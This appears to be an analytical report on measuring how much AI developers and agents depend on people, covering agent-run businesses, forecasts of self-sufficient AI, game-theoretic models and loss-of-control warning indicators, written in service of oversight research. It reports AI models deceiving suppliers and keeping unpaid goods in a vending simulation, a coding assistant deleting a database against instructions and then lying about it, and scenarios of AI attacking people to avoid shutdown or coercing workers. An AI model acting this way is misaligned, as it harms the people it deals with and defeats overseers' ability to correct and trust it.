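The table omits chips, computing power and electricity because their suppliers didn't threaten to withhold them over a developer's conduct in any of these cases. They could still give more leverage than anything in the table, since a developer needs processors to survive but doesn't need the Pentagon. Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors came closest to testing this. But the District Court blocked the ban before anyone could learn how long Anthropic would have lasted without Amazon, Google and Microsoft,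 which were still offering its models in June.

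## How much do AI agents themselves need people?

AI agents and the developers that run them need different things. A developer that lost its processors would still have staff, money and offices, but its agents would stop. Either can also come to depend less on people while the other doesn't. For example, a developer that replaces most of its staff with agents needs fewer people, but the agents still depend on everyone who keeps their hardware running.

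### What people supply today

In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. People prepared and served the food, and Andon Labs provided a budget of $21,000. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Andon Labs also signed the lease.

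Mona did most of a manager's job but still needed people for everything in this table:

| What an agent needs | Who supplies it today | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chipmakers, and whoever owns the computer | Factories that run without people |
| Power | Utilities and their workers | Robots that run power stations and grids |
| Repair | Technicians | Robots that can fix machines, including other robots |
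| Money | An owner or customer | Earning more than it costs to run, or theft |
| Legal standing | A person or company that signs contracts and holds the accounts | A law that lets agents own property and make contracts |

A parliament could end AI agents' need for a human signatory with one vote, but it could not legislate away their need for technicians. Their need for money falls somewhere between the two, and several companies have tested it.

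### Can agents pay for themselves?

Customers already pay billions of dollars for agents that work under human direction. An agent working on its own would also have to decide what to sell, find buyers and pay for its computing.

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 real online businesses run by AI agents, five for each of three leading models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a website. The agents got no human help, could not send unsolicited sales messages, and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

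| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, largely because it spent little. If these losses leave out the cost of running the models, the true losses were larger. But 77 hours is too short to judge a new business, and a person with $1,000 might well have lost money too.

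Mona, an AI that runs a café in Stockholm, has been in business longer. In its first month or so the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, including set-up costs, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By November it usually made fewer than ten sales a day, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue, before any wages or rent.

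Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. The shop was losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

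In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours. It gained five users and no new revenue, and its cash fell from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which probably includes the cost of running the model.

Agents have done better when they did not have to find their own customers. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job. In the second phase, with better models and tools, Anthropic found that losing weeks became rare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and customers who manipulated the agent remained serious obstacles.

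Agents also do well in simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. After a simulated year, their average balances ranged from about $9,000 to $15,500. Some of that profit came from conduct that would bring lawsuits in the real world. All three new models deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

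For now, an agent that had to find its own customers would probably run out of money, which gives its owner leverage over it. That leverage may not last, since Anthropic's shop lost money in one phase and made money in the next. The trials also do not cover agents that steal money or computing power instead of earning it.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Even a profitable agent would depend on the people who run power stations and make chips. In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for when that dependence ends. To reach it, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died.

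To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to use robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings. They could make some extra copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently. To make more copies after that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need new technology to cope with scarce materials, pollution from their own industry, and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

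The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. AI might be able to run a power station through robots while people still do the work. If those people died, the AI might lose power before it could build the robots. Cotra expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short. She argues that AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work once they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

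Deployment also makes progress easier to observe, because outsiders can count robots in factories more easily than they can judge what an unreleased model could do.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She warns against waiting for it before taking precautions, because AI systems that still rely on people for physical work might take over by manipulating or coercing them.

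### Why Lee expects it to take much longer

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated the forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's general reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. About six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He also has four more specific reasons.

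A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are nowhere near matching this. Cotra suspects the robots' main weakness is their "brains", as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robot bodies useful.

**Repair.** A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week for a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying, however good its software is.

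Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

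Some of the tasks that machines cannot do are scattered across many sites. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site to do the 1% of the work that its machines cannot. The same is true of logging and of work on telephone poles and in the crawl spaces under buildings. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions together.

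Cotra's answer on tacit knowledge is strongest for chip factories, where demand is high and skilled workers are scarce. It is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested. For those suppliers, Cotra's forecast depends on general-purpose robots that do not yet exist.

Scale is a problem for her too. Lee talks about needing 100 million to a billion robots. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, roughly the rate Cotra mentions, and doubled production every year, the total would not pass 100 million until the fourteenth year. But fewer robots might be enough. Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI might skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Counting robots would give no warning of this, though Lee thinks it could take decades.

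### How many people, and how skilled?

Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more useful for policy, such as how many people a given population of AI systems needs and how much those people have to know. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole process of making and running AI, record what people and machines do at each step, and track how the number of people changes.

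In one version, AI supplies all the expertise and directs unskilled people, who do physical work wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he rejects Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. He thinks the number would be far higher, possibly tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are so scattered.

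The number of people an AI system needs affects how easily people could refuse to cooperate with it. A system that needed ten million people would have to keep a large part of society working. Cotra points out that a system needing only a thousand might manage with a small group of willing supporters or people it had coerced.

Skilled workers are harder to replace. If the AI supplies the knowledge a job requires, it can replace a worker who refuses with almost anyone. People would therefore have more leverage if the AI depended on 10,000 jobs that only trained engineers can do than if it depended on 10,000 that anyone can do by following its instructions through an earpiece. A count of workers should also record how long each kind takes to train.

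Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch in the next few years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the production of humanoid robots, and progress in software that lets robots handle unfamiliar situations. Lee would pay particular attention to robots' cost and how easy they are to repair. He adds that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do a lot, perhaps if the machines they use had bigger knobs.

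Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it meant if specialised machines took over 95% to 99% of the work in mines and factories but companies bought few humanoid robots. Cotra would see AI production becoming steadily more automated, as she predicts. Lee would take it as a sign that people remain essential for the last few percent. A removal test could help settle who is right.

### Adequacy and the removal test

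In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all human workers from any major sector of the economy would always have cut its output by 100%. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval farms did, but the machines would stand still with nobody to operate them. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first keep producing something without people, however badly, so that the loss is less than 100%.

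She also defines two later milestones. A sector reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now just makes a computer play worse.

The removal test turns this into a measurement that can be made long before adequacy, and for any group of people:

share remaining after time t = output at time t without the group / output at time t with the group

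For all the people in a sector, adequacy means this share stays above zero, and supremacy means it rises above 1. Cotra has also defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%, which is a share above 0.75.

The time is essential because stocks can hide dependence. Suppose machines can do nine of a supply chain's ten steps without help but cannot do the tenth at all. If a warehouse holds six months' supply of whatever the tenth step makes, output stays at 100% for six months after the people leave and then drops to zero. An average automation score of 90% would not show the delay or the drop to zero.

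The result also depends on which group of people is removed. If either of two repair crews can cover for the other, removing one changes nothing, but removing both stops the factory. Someone who tested each crew separately would conclude that the factory needed neither.

As with the faster research at Anthropic, people can still be necessary when machines contribute a lot. Cotra estimates that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people.

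Cotra thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy. She expects that if agents replaced all the researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not be shocked if AI had already reached adequacy. This would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. The production of chips, power and robots would reach the same milestones later.

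### Could trade give AI a reason to keep the peace?

A removal test measures an agent's need for people, but in Lo and Zhao's model, that need restrains AI systems only if they gain something by behaving well. Under present law, an agent can't keep anything it earns through good behavior. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026) argues that this makes conflict likely and that giving AI systems some legal rights would help.

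They consider future AI systems that have goals of their own, can plan around what people will do, and are powerful enough to have some chance of winning a conflict but not certain to win. The law treats such a system as its developer's property. The developer gains by deleting or retraining a system whose goals differ from its own, and courts and police would take the developer's side. The system therefore has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game with illustrative payoffs:

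| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack means any attempt to permanently disempower the other side, including shutting an AI system down. If the other side attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by staying peaceful. If the other side is peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

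Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. That right would transfer value from people to AI, so AI would expect people to revoke the right later. It would also fail if the payoffs changed slightly. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs to stay peaceful and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

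#### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time.

In their example, each completed trade gives both sides 3. Without an enforceable contract, either could cheat and get 5 while the other got nothing, so neither would trade. With one, cheating no longer pays. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than it could get from an attack:

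| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side's best response is now to trade if the other trades, but still to attack if the other attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. With these payoffs, a side that expects 1,667 trades should choose peace only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will too. That threshold falls to 50% if it expects 2,000 trades and 20% if it expects 3,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI is still weak, because making this sacrifice would be a believable sign that people intend to cooperate.

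The result also depends on how much less later gains are worth than immediate ones. Later gains are usually worth less, but Salib and Goldstein ignore this and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, however, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than an attack yields. The argument therefore holds only if trades are very frequent or very valuable.

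The model also hides a more serious weakness by assuming that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep some of its earlier gains, so it would compare the gains from attacking with those from future trade. If an AI system expected only 1,000 more trades with people, worth 3,000 in total, it would do better to attack at once, even if trade had never been higher. Copeland made the same point about countries that expect to lose their markets.

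Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including research on trade and war and the finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. All of this evidence comes from trade between people, where neither side could expect to replace the other's labour entirely.

#### When people have little left to sell

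Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. Once AI had bought whatever resources it wanted, only human labour would give it a reason to keep trading.

They argue that human labour could stay valuable even if AI were better at every task. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant anyway, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. AI systems might similarly pay people to maintain servers, to free their scarce chips for more valuable work.

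But comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. The most an AI system would pay for a job is:

value of an hour of its time × hours it would need to do the job itself

The lawyer would pay at most $1,000 × 0.5 = $500 for an hour of the accountant's work. If she could prepare the return in one minute, she would pay at most about $17. The limit would stay at $500 only if her own time became 30 times as valuable. So human wages could collapse if AI improved faster at the jobs people do than at its own most valuable work. More chips could also reduce the value of each hour of AI time.

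Salib and Goldstein add that an AI system's reason to hire people depends on which resource is scarce. People don't consume AI chips, so a system short of chips could gain by hiring them. But people do need energy. If energy were the main limit, a system that could do the same work as people with less energy would have a strong reason to take the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might remove this limit by inventing fusion reactors, which is possible but can't be relied on.

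The AI might also force people to work without pay. Salib and Goldstein assume that conflict destroys the benefits of human labour because it kills the labourers. But if an AI system needed only a few thousand technicians, it could coerce them and do without everyone else, which is why Cotra sees a danger in AI needing only a small number of people.

#### The authors' own limits

Salib and Goldstein do not claim that rights would make AI safe. A system that could defeat people with almost no losses would have no reason to trade with them, whatever the law. They also acknowledge that AI could use its earnings to become that strong, in which case rights would only have postponed the conflict and made it worse for people. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. They would also deny AI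 systems the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. They worry, too, that people may not be able to retrain as fast as AI changes which skills are useful.

They still conclude that rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights. If people could control such systems in some other way, letting them build up wealth would be much riskier by comparison.

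Such rights would also complicate any measure of dependence. An agent with its own bank account would no longer need an owner to pay its bills or sign its contracts, so it would look less dependent on people. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, it would have more to lose by attacking people.

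## How would an index be built, and would it warn in time?

An index of dependence would have to turn the removal test and the conditions for leverage into regularly updated figures. Nobody publishes such an index, but one could borrow from the ways researchers have proposed to measure human influence over society, people's power in group decisions, and signs that AI systems are escaping control.

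### Human influence over society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest different metrics for the economy, culture and politics:

| Area | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises; how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people |
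| Culture | The share of popular content created mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well models can persuade people or invent ideologies |
| Politics | How complex legislation is; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

They would also watch how influence passes from one area to another, for example through AI's part in lobbying.

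Several of these would be hard to calculate. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that an AI model drafts for $5 and a lawyer checks in ten minutes. National accounts would record at most $5 as the AI company's contribution, so AI's share of GDP would look tiny however much of the work it did. Complex legislation is also a doubtful sign, because laws were long and hard to read before AI could draft them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that there is often no outside standard for judging such metrics, and they leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

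Most of these metrics measure how much influence people still have. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, a measure of that need should change earlier and give more warning.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) compiles figures on companies' use of AI, how concentrated AI investment is, and how much electricity data centres use. It concludes that human work remains central but is moving towards supervision, judgement and accountability. These figures measure how far AI has spread, but not whether anything would stop if the human supervisors left.

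### Who can decide an outcome

Moon and Boudreaux, of the research organisation RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if it would lose that power without any one of them. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

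In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three can decide, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all human. The table shows what happens if AI members join, each with one vote.

| AI members added | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Of these, all human | Fewest people in a minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 1 |
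| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 0 |

The membership of the minimal coalitions shows that decisions can come to depend less on people, even as the size of a minimal coalition doubles from three to six. With four AI members, the five people can get their way without AI votes only if they all agree. With six, the AI members can decide everything without the people if they vote together, which copies of one model might well do.

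Moon and Boudreaux describe two other ways for people to lose power. People may leave the committee, or AI may control the agenda. If an AI system cuts 50 proposals to two and five people vote on those two, a record of the members and their votes would suggest that people were in full control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls control of the agenda the most subtle of the three, because people never learn which options the AI left out.

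In the model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides every question. That alone does not mean AI has taken over, since a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, all five members. The end state is dangerous if the coalition leaves people out and they cannot get back in. Boudreaux argues that they might not be able to, because the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive.

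An index of dependence could count refusals in the same way, by measuring the smallest group of people who could stop a developer's work by withdrawing. Forty technicians at one factory could organise more easily than 10,000 engineers in three countries, though they would also be easier to buy off.

### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI systems that their operators can no longer restrain or correct. An "indicator" is something to watch for, and an "indication" is evidence that it has happened.

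Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. They define warning levels from 0, when nobody has observed any of these, to 5, when control has failed and corrections no longer work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

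A case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe shows how hard their levels are to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion. The researchers count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident it belongs at level 2, but it also involved concealment, harm and three indicators, all of which appear in the description of level 4. The researchers take no position on which level the world has reached.

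These indicators would miss much of decoupling, because it could happen even if every AI system behaved well. But the practice of writing the list in advance is worth copying. Indicators of decoupling might include definite events that outsiders could date, such as a developer letting agents release new models without human approval, a chip factory running for a week with no staff on site, or a court enforcing a contract that an agent signed on its own behalf.

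### Building the index

An index first needs a list of parties. One side would list each large developer and, separately, the agents it runs, since the two need different things. The other side should list outside groups that can act together, such as a union, a regulator or a supplier. An entry for "the public" would be of little use, because the public has no way to collectively refuse to cooperate.

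The next step is to list the inputs and trace each one back to the people who produce it. For computing, that means going past the cloud companies to the engineers at TSMC.

For each input, someone must then estimate the share that people supply, which depends on whether it is measured in tasks or spending. Suppose people do 10 of 100 tasks at $100 each, and AI does the other 90 at $1 each. People do 10% of the tasks but receive $1,000 of the $1,090 spent, or 92%. The formula for leverage uses shares of spending, but an index should include both figures, because a high share of spending may only mean that AI is cheap.

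A single input to the index can take a lot of work to measure. To estimate how much of its research Claude leads, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages in July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. In August, AI at least collaborated in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

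The index also needs an elasticity of substitution between human and AI work. If the price of AI work halves relative to human work, and companies respond by buying four times as much AI work for each hour of human work, the elasticity is 2, because 2² = 4. If they bought 64 times as much, the elasticity would be 6. AI improves while it gets cheaper, so some of the increase reflects better quality, and this method would overestimate the elasticity.

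The last measurement is the removal test. No developer will remove all its staff for a test, but holidays, strikes and illness already remove some of them. Researchers could compare a team whose reviewers were away for two weeks with a similar team whose reviewers stayed. They would need longer absences to see what happens when stocks of finished work run out. Deliberate tests have a drawback, because a company that practises working without its reviewers learns how to replace them.

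### Why an average would mislead

Suppose the index covers seven inputs and records how much of a developer's output would stop within a year if people withheld each one. Losing chips would stop 100%, and losing any of the other six would stop 10%, so the average is about 23%. Later the developer finds a replacement for chips, so losing them would stop only 10%, but the figure for each of the other inputs rises to 25%. The average is still about 23%, although no single group can stop the developer any more.

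The index should therefore list the weakest links in a developer's supply separately. These are the inputs whose loss would stop the most work soonest. For each one, it should report:

- the share of output lost after a week, a month and a year
- the smallest group of people who could cause that loss
- whether they could afford to refuse, and whether the developer would believe them

Governments and journalists will want a single number anyway. The least misleading one may be a count of the inputs whose loss would halve a developer's output within six months. In the example, if losing chips would reduce output that quickly, the count falls from one to zero while the average stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a score from 0 to 1 for people's effective influence, but only as shorthand, and notes that the score doesn't show how influence is divided among people.

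### A worked example

An imaginary developer buys research work, such as experiments and test questions, from 10 outside suppliers. Human work accounts for 95% of what it pays them, and AI for the rest. A few years later it has 40 suppliers, but many of them run AI agents, and the human share has fallen to 50%.

The earlier formula for the loss of suppliers also covers the loss of all the people at once. The cost of getting the same research is multiplied by:

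(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

Here w is the human share of spending and s is the elasticity between human and AI work. When s is 2, the multiplier is 1/0.05 = 20 at first and 1/0.5 = 2 later. The table assumes the developer's spending on outside research also quadruples.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | 10 | 40 |
| Human share of spending | 95% | 50% |
| Payments for human work | $95 million | $200 million |
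| Cost multiplier without people, elasticity of 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Cost multiplier without people, elasticity of 6 | 1.8 | 1.15 |

People lose most of their leverage over the developer, even though the number of ties quadruples and payments for human work more than double. Either figure would wrongly suggest that the developer had come to need people more. If outside research makes up a tenth of the developer's costs, losing the people would at first have raised its total costs by 35%, and later by only 7%. If AI has also become a closer substitute for human work, so that the elasticity of substitution has risen from 2 to 6, the later figure is 1.4%.

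The elasticity matters as much as the human share. With people doing 95% of the work, the multiplier is 20 or 1.8 depending on the elasticity assumed. Because there is no agreed estimate for research work, an index should include results for a range of values. The formula also fails if the elasticity is 1 or less, as it would be if people did something essential that AI could not do at all. In that case, no amount of spending could keep the research going without them.

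### How old would the figures be?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), tried several other ways of analysing METR's data. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so the speed of progress is more certain than its level.

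The table compares that speed with the usual age of official US figures. The lower age applies on the day a figure comes out, and the higher age applies just before the next figure replaces it.

| Source | Age of the newest figure | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of quarterly GDP | 1 to 4 months | 1.2 to 2.2 times |
| Quarterly company accounts | 1.5 to 5 months | 1.3 to 2.6 times |
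| Headcount in a company's annual report | 2 to 14 months | 1.5 to 15 times |
| Annual tables of what industries buy from each other | 9 to 21 months | 6 to 57 times |

The last column is only a rough guide to what could change between reports, because a developer's need for people does not halve when a model can do tasks twice as long. The sources that come out fastest are the least informative, because quarterly GDP figures contain almost no information about who does the work inside an AI company.

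Privileged access does not remove the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive confidential data to assess the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It came out 113 days later, on 5 November, a delay of about one doubling time.

Outsiders also need time to respond:

useful warning = time from the change to the event − delay in publication − time needed to act

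A measure might start to fall two years before people lose their leverage. If the figures take nine months to appear and a new law takes another 18 months, the warning comes three months too late. If the figures took only two months, there would be four months to spare.

Annual figures might be good enough for chips and electricity, because factories and power stations take years to build and outsiders can watch the construction, but they are nearly useless for research staff. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August. A change like that could happen entirely between two annual headcounts.

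### Smoothly or all at once?

The number of people a developer needs could fall steadily even while losing them would still stop its research completely. Suppose research consists of 100 necessary tasks, and AI learns to do five more each month. The share that needs people falls steadily to zero over 20 months. If the people left after 19 months, the research would still stop because nobody could do the last five tasks, but if they left a month later, it would continue unaffected.

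A shrinking workforce can keep its leverage for decades, as dockworkers have. From the 1950s, shipping containers greatly reduced the number of workers needed to load a ship. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers still closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years.

Most work is less rigid than the 100 tasks. A company can do a task badly, skip it or find a way around it, as Germany did when it lost Russian gas. The damage would therefore probably start to shrink before AI could do the last task. The more essential the last human tasks are, the more suddenly dependence will end.

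At present those tasks seem to involve judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many jobs involve this kind of judgement, so if models acquire it, they may take over the remaining tasks at about the same time. An index that counted those tasks would then give little warning.

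Developers might come to need chips more as they need researchers less. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that a shortage of computing has not yet held back the acceleration at Anthropic. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck, but that one could still appear later. If it does, chipmakers would gain leverage as researchers lost it, and the index would need separate entries for chips and researchers to show the change.

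AI progress might also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If improvement stopped with five tasks still requiring humans, dependence could level off for years, and a warning based on the earlier trend would have been a false alarm.

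People's ability to take work back from AI could disappear more abruptly than their jobs do. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society whose shared knowledge depends on individuals continuing to learn. Very accurate AI gives people less reason to learn, and according to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, a critical level of shared knowledge can act as a tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and workers will stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it. The number of people training for an essential job could therefore fall years before the job is automated, which makes it one of the more promising early signs.

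### Thresholds without a past case

An index also needs thresholds for action. Economists can test a recession indicator's thresholds against many past recessions. But no AI developer has yet stopped needing people, so nobody can count how often a given reading came before that event and how often it was a false alarm.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A good early-warning threshold should come well before the danger, so a crossing while risk is low would be expected. The worry is that METR, even with so much access, could say only that a crossing was plausible.

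Older industries might provide a partial test of the index. In 1919 about 8,000 telephone operators in New England went on strike, stopped the service within hours, and won a pay rise in less than a week. When some 350,000 American telephone workers struck in 1947, automatic exchanges kept many local calls going, and the strike achieved much less. Researchers could calculate the index for telephone companies in the years between, to see which measures fell first and how early. They should also include industries that automated without their workers losing leverage, because only those cases could show whether the index gives false alarms.

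Thresholds could also be based on what people can still do, which requires no forecast of a catastrophe. For example, regulators might act once no outside group could halve a developer's output within six months. Because any such threshold would be partly arbitrary, the first response should place little burden on the developer, such as monthly reports or an independent removal test. Restrictions on the developer would need stronger evidence.

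### Token jobs

Once an index influences regulation, companies will have a reason to improve their scores without changing how they work. The easiest way is to keep people in jobs where they approve whatever the AI proposes. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Such rules would be clear, but a company could satisfy them by giving votes to people who always agree with the AI.

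Boudreaux would track how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Time is the easiest to check. A reviewer who approves 800 changes in an eight-hour day has, on average, 36 seconds for each. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrides the AI may be careless or may have had nothing to correct. An auditor could find out which by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

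Human review can also take place but cover very few cases. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and that people review about 50 of them. That may be a sensible use of limited attention. But if a company reported only that people reviewed its most serious cases, readers could not tell whether those reviewers saw half of the flagged transcripts or one in 2,000.

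The removal test identifies token jobs only if the tester also assumes that the company drops its own rules. Otherwise, a reviewer can look essential just because a company rule requires the review.

Companies may also exaggerate how much of their work AI does, because investors like to hear that it does most of it. Auditors should compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells regulators, since BASF gave the two very different accounts of its need for Russian gas.

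### What companies would have to disclose

An outside body would need at least the following from each developer every quarter:

- spending on each input by supplier, divided between human and AI work
- the number of people in each essential role, how long their training takes and how many are in training
- stocks of chips and other supplies, and how long they would last
- what happened whenever a team worked without its usual people
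- plans to automate further

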